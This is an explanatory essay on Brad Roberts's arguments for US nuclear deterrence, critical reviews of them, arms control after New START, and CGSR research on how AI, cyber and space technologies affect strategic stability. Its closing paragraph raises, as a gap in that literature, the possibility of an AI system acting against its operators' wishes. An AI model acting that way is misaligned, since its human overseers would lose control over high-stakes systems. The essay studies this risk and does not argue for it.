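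In a passage that Lutsch quotes, Roberts expects the United States and its allies to remain "uncomfortably reliant" on nuclear threats that may not fully work. He still prefers relying on them because he thinks the available alternatives are worse.

### Would other countries join?

Roberts writes that the United States is "apparently alone" among nuclear-armed states in believing it has more weapons than it needs, a passage quoted in *Planning for Armageddon*, a review in the conservative Washington Free Beacon. He also rejects the idea that American cuts would lead others to follow. "Recent history is unkind to this hypothesis", he writes. *non existent nuclear weapons debate*, a review from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, quotes that line with approval.

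That history is a poor test of what restraint can achieve, because the United States cut its nuclear forces after the Cold War but also supported NATO's expansion and withdrew from a treaty limiting missile defenses. William Perry, the Strategic Posture Commission's chairman, argues in his memoir that such choices did much to wreck relations with Russia. Lodal, who reviewed the memoir alongside Roberts's book, reports that Perry had favored a slower and smaller expansion and opposed leaving the treaty. Russia's failure to reciprocate may therefore have been a response to those decisions, and cuts might have fared better without them. This does not help a president who wants cuts now, because Russia's leaders will remember those decisions as well as the earlier cuts.

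Lodal was more hopeful about a negotiated agreement. He thought in 2016 that Russia, short of energy revenue and under sanctions, might find renewed nuclear cooperation in its interest. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and no treaty had replaced New START when it expired in February 2026. Roberts's prediction has held up better, though ten years of Russian behavior does not prove that no offer would have worked.

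Even some friendly reviewers noticed that the book offers little on diplomacy. The Washington Free Beacon's *America Needs Nuclear Weapons—and the World Needs Us to Have Them* says that Roberts quickly dismisses political or arms control agreements as a way to deal with Russia, China or North Korea. Lodal likewise finds little diplomacy and no arms control in Roberts's proposals for North Korea. Roberts replies, in effect, that the administration had made a serious and sustained effort with disappointing results. That is a better answer for Russia and China than for North Korea, where his proposals are almost entirely military.

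Other reviewers thought the book neglected some countries. Moenster wanted more on Iran and the chance that others in the Middle East would follow it toward a bomb, while the first Washington Free Beacon review faulted the book for leaving out India and Pakistan. Roberts had excluded the South Asian competition because his subject was American deterrence policy. The omission matters little for a treaty with Russia, but abolition would require India, Pakistan and Israel to give up their weapons too. According to Lutsch, Roberts saw no international consensus for that.

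### Would cutting alone do harm?

Lodal challenges the size of the arsenal. He writes that 400 nuclear weapons exploding on Russian targets could destroy Russia's military and economy. Because some weapons would not be ready or would fail, the United States might need about 1,000 to be sure of 400 hits. In 2016 it had more than twice that many deployed. He also writes that American planners have long treated other enemies as a "lesser included case", meaning that a force big enough for Russia is big enough for everyone else. As Lodal reads him, Roberts would instead add up the weapons needed for each opponent.

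Lodal also disagrees with Roberts about what the weapons are for. During the Cold War, NATO threatened to use nuclear weapons first because it doubted that it could stop a Soviet tank army by other means. Lodal argues that American and European conventional forces could now defeat any Russian invasion, and that the only remaining purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter others from using theirs. Under Roberts's Red theory, however, Russia might seize land before NATO's stronger forces arrived and then threaten nuclear use to keep it. But in that case NATO would be deterring a nuclear strike, which is the purpose Lodal accepts. The two disagree more about whether the United States needs flexible options for fighting a limited nuclear war.

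Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center who reviewed the book for Arms Control Wonk, found no military case in it for large numbers of weapons. He writes that Roberts defends them on political grounds, arguing that a force smaller than Russia's would send the wrong signal to Putin and to European allies, and that a force cut to near the size of China's might tempt Beijing to seek parity. Krepon thinks a few weapons are enough to deter a clear-thinking enemy. Roberts could reply with the Healey theorem, because allies may judge American resolve partly by numbers. But governments can change what allies look for, and American officials who treat parity with Russia as essential may be teaching allies to want it.

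Later events have weakened the argument about China. China greatly expanded its nuclear forces even though the United States had not cut its own to anywhere near China's level, so the large American arsenal evidently did not discourage the expansion. But the build-up supports Roberts's other premise, that other nuclear powers were not ready to join in cuts.

Krepon also criticized the Obama administration for adding missile defenses and conventional weapons to its nuclear forces instead of using them as substitutes. Roberts (2020), in an essay for the journal *Daedalus*, describes a similar accumulation under earlier presidents. Congress committed the country to a national missile defense in 1999, and George W. Bush's administration planned a "new triad" that combined nuclear and non-nuclear strike forces with missile defenses and a responsive infrastructure. Roberts describes the Obama administration's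 work as an effort to rebalance deterrence. The new tools would count as substitutes only if they allowed the United States to give up nuclear weapons it would otherwise have kept, and Krepon saw little sign that they had.

Roberts's program for the arsenal was conservative. He supported replacing the bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, along with the aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons to allied regions, but he did not endorse new low-yield warheads. Lodal complains that the book ignores a danger to crisis stability in the existing system. If early warning showed an attack under way, a president might have very little time to decide whether to launch. Lodal wants a command system that protects the president and possible successors well enough for them to decide deliberately. Replacing old missiles with new ones would not provide such a system. Nor does he simply want to take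 weapons off alert, since some may need to be on alert to survive.

### After New START

When New START expired, the policy question changed from whether to cut further to whether to build more. In February 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the treaty's expiry ended an outdated two-country model. According to Peczeli and colleagues, he argued that any new agreement had to include China, and that ending "unilateral restraint" was a precondition for serious arms control. Another State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, wanted an agreement to cover all of Russia's nuclear weapons, including the shorter-range ones that New START left out.

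Roberts's two premises imply that the United States should not cut its arsenal alone, but they do not settle whether it should build more weapons or keep the same number. The case for more depends on whether the country might have to deter Russia and China at the same time. Paul Amato argued in 2025 that it might, and that the United States should size its nuclear forces for two wars. Lodal's "lesser included case" would then no longer hold, because weapons committed to Russia could not also cover China. At a Senate hearing three days before Rubio's article, Senator Jack Reed warned that an unconstrained arms race, anxious allies and renewed nuclear testing could make matters worse.

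The effect of China's nuclear build-up on stability depends largely on its purpose. In 2025, Cunningham found little evidence that Beijing wanted a competitive nuclear posture like those of the Cold War superpowers, but she also found a gap between what Chinese experts say and what China is building. If Beijing wants only a force that can survive an attack, the build-up could eventually make a crisis safer. Wu urges Beijing to accept that reassurance can help prevent nuclear war and arms races, and asks Washington to restrain its own strategic capabilities. The United States holds that restraint must be mutual, so each government has a reason to wait for the other.

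In February 2025, a study group at the United States Institute of Peace concluded that the long-standing American strategy for stability had failed and would keep failing. It proposed giving deterrence priority again and refocusing diplomacy, reversing the Obama-era emphasis. CGSR scheduled a workshop on the diplomatic side for May 2026, covering what Washington, Moscow and Beijing would want to discuss if they agreed to talk, and what they should want to discuss. Peczeli and colleagues included a more hopeful article by Stephen Herzog in the workshop reading. He argues that the international nuclear order has proved durable but now needs active Chinese participation.

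In a 2025 forum in the journal *Survival*, European experts considered the American guarantee less reliable than before, and many urged European governments to explore alternatives. The Polish contribution expressed doubt that British and French nuclear forces could fully replace that guarantee. Roberts's case for the arsenal assumes that American nuclear weapons can assure such allies, but more warheads would do little to reassure an ally that doubts whether a president would risk war on its behalf.

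## Applying the ideas to AI and other new military technologies

Roberts's Red theory already includes new technologies, since Russia or China might attack satellites and computer networks before firing a nuclear weapon. Roberts and his colleagues at CGSR asked more broadly whether AI could make the nuclear relationship between the two sides more or less stable. Software that finds missiles faster or gives earlier warning of an attack could change how leaders on both sides decide whether to escalate.

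### Early work at CGSR

In September 2018, CGSR and Technology for Global Security held a workshop on whether AI should change the American approach to nuclear deterrence. Gasser, Loss and Reddie (2018) report in *Assessing the Strategic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* that participants saw risks to both parts of strategic stability. Governments that can't tell how far their rivals have got with AI feel pressure to compete, as in an arms race. One of them might later gain a real lead and use it in a crisis to force its opponent to escalate or lose. Other participants thought people were exaggerating these dangers, because AI still made too many mistakes and its users often couldn't explain its results.

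Zachary Davis, a senior fellow at CGSR, argued in *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* (2019) that AI could either help or harm stability. He expected machine learning to help intelligence analysts combine information from many sources, which would benefit stability if it led to better decisions. He also warned that AI might combine with other technologies in surprising ways, adding to the confusion of war and the risk of escalation. In a journal version that October, Davis wrote that armed forces were certainly adopting AI, but that its convergence with other technologies was much harder to predict.

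Roberts argued in 2020 that AI could magnify the perceived benefits of competing in cyberspace and outer space, and disrupt the practice of strategic stability. Perceived benefits are enough, because governments may race for an advantage that turns out not to exist. In a progress report the same year on CGSR's first five years, he also wrote that combining cyber and space operations with other forces would give the United States and its allies more non-nuclear ways to deter, defend and, if necessary, escalate. These options would help Blue where Red doubts Blue's nuclear threats.

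### The 2021 literature review

In *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies, Multi-domain Complexity, and Strategic Stability* (February 2021), Roberts reviewed what other experts had learned. He covered English-language work available at the end of 2020, mainly from American and European universities and think tanks. One catalogue alone listed nearly 300 publications, so he selected enough to show the main points of debate. When he found nothing published on a question, he sometimes drew on CGSR workshops.

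Roberts uses "emerging and disruptive technologies" to mean chiefly AI, cyber and space capabilities. Multi-domain complexity is the combined effect of operations on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, alongside nuclear forces. Roberts found that most studies examined one technology at a time, although a commander in a crisis would face several at once.

He also complained that many authors assumed, rather than showed, that a technology was disruptive and therefore dangerous. He writes that all new technologies disrupt something, usually for both good and ill, and that a skilled competitor may benefit. Authors often called a technology destabilizing without explaining how, or wrote as if everyone agreed on what stability requires. A satellite that photographs an enemy's missile bases, for example, could help destroy the missiles, but it could also show that nobody is preparing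 to launch them.

Roberts sorted the claims he found into 14 possible impacts, with four in peacetime, four in a crisis and six in war. The table summarizes two claims about each.

| Phase | What may change | One claim | Another claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | Gaining an advantage | The first to master the technologies gain an edge | Any edge will probably be brief |
| Peacetime | Willingness to accept mutual restraint | Falls, because rivals may compete in secret | Rises over time, because nobody can escape vulnerability |
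| Peacetime | Verifying treaties | Easier, because more is visible | Harder, because there is more room for covert activity |
| Peacetime | Alliances | Stronger, because advanced allies gain military power | Weaker, because some allies fear being left behind |
| Crisis | Assessing the adversary's actions | Harder, because covert action is easier | Easier, because enemy forces are more visible |
| Crisis | Consulting and deliberating | Leaders have less time and clarity | Leaders rely more on autonomous systems |
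| Crisis | Signalling | Confusion obscures messages | Direct channels make messages clearer |
| Crisis | Combining operations for strategic effect | Advanced states get better at it | Dominating the battlefield gets harder |
| War | Starting a war | Early, decisive action becomes more attractive | The effects are gradual |
| War | Value of striking first | Rises with better targeting | Falls as forces become harder to destroy |
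| War | Controlling the war | Harder, with less time to read the enemy's intent | Easier for the side that combines its operations best |
| War | Incentives for nuclear use | Rise, as conventional and nuclear operations become entangled | Fall, as leaders gain non-nuclear options |
| War | Restoring deterrence | Leaders lose confidence that they could retaliate | Little changes between large nuclear powers |
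| War | De-escalating and ending the war | The effect is unpredictable | Negotiation fails because an attack has destroyed one side's leadership |

Roberts concludes that nearly every hypothesis about disruption has produced a counter-hypothesis, and that the debates may be hard to settle because so little real data exists. His own list has two exceptions, since it contains no hopeful claim about consulting during a crisis or about ending a war. The claim about destroyed leadership came from an off-the-record workshop discussion, so the list shows the range of expert opinion better than the strength of the evidence.

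### An illustration: AI in a Taiwan crisis

Suppose China blockades Taiwan and the United States sends ships and aircraft to break the blockade. Each side has AI software that combines satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted messages to warn of attacks and find targets.

The software could give leaders more time to decide. American analysts might need hours to notice that China's mobile missile launchers have left their bases. If the software detects this within minutes, the president has longer to consult allies and check the warning. But Chinese software could find American aircraft soon after they land at an airfield in the region. American commanders might then want to strike before they had finished checking the warning, for fear of losing the aircraft. Both effects could occur in the same crisis.

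The case for striking first is just as uncertain. If American software could track most of China's launchers, American planners might think one attack could destroy them. Chinese leaders who feared this would have a reason to fire early. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, whom Roberts quotes, argue that accurate weapons and new sensors have made nuclear forces far more vulnerable. But China could use AI to build more convincing decoys. If American planners couldn't tell these from real launchers, a first strike would look much less attractive. Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson, also quoted in the review, doubt that AI will come close enough to perfection to overturn deterrence.

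Signals could become clearer or more confusing. If China sent its launchers into the hills only to protect them, good surveillance could show that the crews weren't preparing to fire, but the software might also mistake the move for the start of an attack. Brendan Green and Austin Long point out that the secrecy that makes some capabilities effective in battle can hinder deterrence. If the United States had secretly broken into a Chinese command network, Chinese leaders couldn't take account of the weakness unless they knew about it, and if Washington revealed it, they could repair it.

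### Two stories and their flaws

Roberts describes two stories that a reader could piece together from the literature. In the catastrophic story, the complexity of new technologies overwhelms governments and leads to disaster. This story wrongly assumes that the problems will arrive almost together, when the technologies are maturing at different rates. In the optimistic story, governments see the risks and restrain themselves. But no major power can accept staying out of a competition if that would leave it badly exposed.

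His own forecast falls between the two. He expects new technologies to magnify existing sources of instability in a crisis, but to have only a marginal effect on the nuclear threshold. No technology then in view offered the prospect of completely eliminating an enemy's ability to retaliate. An attacker who destroyed 95 of an enemy's 100 nuclear missiles could still be hit by the remaining five.

Because competitors cannot escape this vulnerability, Roberts thinks restraint may become possible once they lose hope of a lasting advantage. He wants policymakers to have arms control ideas ready for that moment. New rules for crises would probably also need a near-disaster to prompt them and diplomats to champion them. But each new technology can revive the hope of an advantage, and even a lead of a few months could be worth having for a government that planned to use it at once.

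### Which claim holds, and when

A list of opposed claims is more useful if someone can say when each is likely to hold. Three CGSR researchers attempted this in *Nuclear decisionmaking, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies* (Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky, 2022). They looked at technologies likely to matter between 2025 and 2030 and followed an imagined regional war through five decisions:

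1. whether to send nuclear signals;
2. whether to make a limited first use of nuclear weapons;
3. how to respond to an enemy's limited use;
4. whether to widen the attacks;
5. whether to wage all-out nuclear war.

For each decision, they considered six factors, including the leader's grasp of the situation, control over forces and the risk of escalation. All 30 cells of the resulting grid contain both a plus and a minus.

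The study is more informative about timing. AI-assisted surveillance, fast manoeuvring missiles with low-yield warheads, and cyber and anti-satellite weapons could together tempt a leader to strike early. Together they could also allow a more limited reply to an enemy's nuclear strike, but some capabilities would be unavailable by then, because a cyberattack may work only once and battle damage may cut off the sensors that decision software needs. Durkalec and colleagues also expect political and military aims to matter more than technology in many cases. They repeat Roberts's finding about counter-hypotheses but do not independently confirm it, because Durkalec led the team that produced the bibliography for the 2021 review and Roberts commented on the new study.

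Which claim is right may depend on whether a country is confident that it could retaliate after a first strike. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that countries with this confidence have less reason to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear systems. North Korea and Pakistan might therefore find automation more tempting than the United States does. He thinks Russia's weakness in conventional forces could explain its interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers. But he acknowledges that nobody yet has the evidence to settle the matter. A country's confidence in its forces may also depend on AI, because a rival's AI surveillance could weaken it.

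Horowitz also expects the danger to change as people gain experience with AI. At first they may trust it too much, a tendency called automation bias. Accidents may then make them trust it too little, until they learn what it can do. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned. An officer who trusted the system too much might have passed the warning on.

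Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people performed a monitoring task with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events it failed to flag and followed its bad advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. The experiments didn't involve nuclear weapons, but they show that keeping a person in charge doesn't guarantee that they will catch the machine's mistakes. Training could reduce the problem. Horowitz also makes the hopeful claim missing from Roberts's list, that faster detection could give leaders more time to deliberate.

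### The ability to retaliate

Later work mostly supports Roberts's judgement that new technologies will not make retaliation impossible. *Techno-Optimism, Geopolitics, and the Future of AI* (Buchanan, Christenson and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop on AI that CGSR held in January 2024. Panelists thought that AI in nuclear command systems posed little risk to stability, and noted that it was not then used to launch weapons autonomously. They expected AI to help countries hide nuclear forces as well as find them. For example, an underwater decoy could imitate the sound of a submarine and draw hunters away from the real one.

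Horowitz explains that an attacker who finds a mobile launcher must still send its location to a weapon, which must arrive before the launcher moves. To disarm a country, the attacker would have to do this for every launcher across a large territory at nearly the same time. Submarines are even harder targets, because the small underwater drones that might track them have limited power and communicate poorly through seawater.

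But a first strike doesn't have to succeed completely to affect stability. In December 2025, a CGSR workshop compared the long-term military positions of the United States, Russia and China, an exercise called a net assessment. Roberts was one of nine people who prepared the summary, *The Dynamic Tripolar Strategic Balance* (Arroyo, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025). Participants generally valued damage limitation, which includes destroying part of an enemy's nuclear force so that fewer warheads reach their targets. The enemy could still retaliate, but it would have reason to build more missiles or to fire the ones it has before they are destroyed.

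Arroyo and colleagues write that Russia and China appear to believe they remain vulnerable to an American first strike. Horowitz's reasoning implies that this belief should make them more willing to take risks with AI. Durkalec and colleagues add that a desperate leader late in a war might accept a high error rate, because even a poor attack would destroy some of the enemy's weapons. Roberts's point about retaliation still looks sound, but it is therefore weaker evidence that the effect on the nuclear threshold will be marginal.

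### Gains in AI cyber capability

AI systems have become much better at breaking into computer networks since 2021, and the strongest can now take over some simulated company networks without human help. But these tests don't show whether AI could disable a nuclear force. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to block, at the right moment, every route by which a launch order could reach submarines, aircraft and land-based missiles.

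The gains matter more for their effect on leaders' fears. For Arroyo and colleagues, an assured ability to retaliate includes nuclear command systems that can withstand cyberattack. Leaders who expect to lose contact with their forces might let lower-ranking commanders fire, or plan to launch as soon as they are warned of an attack. Either policy makes an accidental or mistaken launch more likely. Better cyber weapons could therefore increase the danger of nuclear war without making a disarming strike possible.

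Cyberattacks on an enemy's nuclear command could also mislead the attacker. Jon Lindsay and Erik Gartzke, whom Roberts quotes, argue that such attacks make nuclear deterrence more likely to fail. The attacker may stand firm in a crisis because it thinks it has disabled the enemy's weapons, while the enemy keeps escalating because it doesn't know about the intrusion. If the cyberattack then fails, both sides have taken risks they would otherwise have avoided.

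### Competition without restraint

The December 2025 summary seems to conflict with Roberts's earlier objection to the catastrophic story. It describes a "super-convergence" of changing technologies that has pushed the world past a tipping point, whereas in 2021 he stressed that they were maturing at different rates. But the summary does not identify the technologies or present evidence that they have converged. The phrase appears in a passage about how slowly the United States develops new weapons, and AI comes up only briefly, mainly because Russia had fallen behind in it. The summary also records a group discussion, so it does not establish that Roberts himself had changed his mind.

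The restraint that Roberts thought possible had not come about. The 2025 summary recommends that the United States seek superiority in cyberspace and space, which it defines as an advantage that lasts long enough to use. One panel even called for "optimum instability", so that adversaries could not be confident that a war they started would stay non-nuclear. Another panel preferred that strategic stability guide American forces. The recommendation to seek superiority came even though panelists at the 2024 workshop had considered it futile to try to monopolize AI and expected other countries to catch up at lower cost.

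Horowitz suggests measures that governments could accept while still hoping for an advantage, as long as they share an interest in avoiding accidental war. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. Horowitz also proposes an agreement to share information about autonomous military systems, modelled on the US-Soviet agreement to prevent dangerous incidents at sea. But the countries least sure that they could retaliate may be the least willing to promise human control, because they fear losing their leaders before anyone can give an order.

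Most of this work treats AI as a tool that may fail or that people may trust too much, and largely leaves out the possibility that people could lose control of an AI system. Participants in the 2018 workshop thought that leaders would be very unlikely to knowingly hand launch authority to AI. But Gasser and colleagues write that whether automated systems would always respond to human preferences was "beyond the scope of the workshop". Roberts's review includes greater reliance on autonomous systems, but none of its 14 impacts concerns an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes. Horowitz limits his article to AI built for specific tasks and sets aside more general systems that could work out for themselves how to solve new problems.
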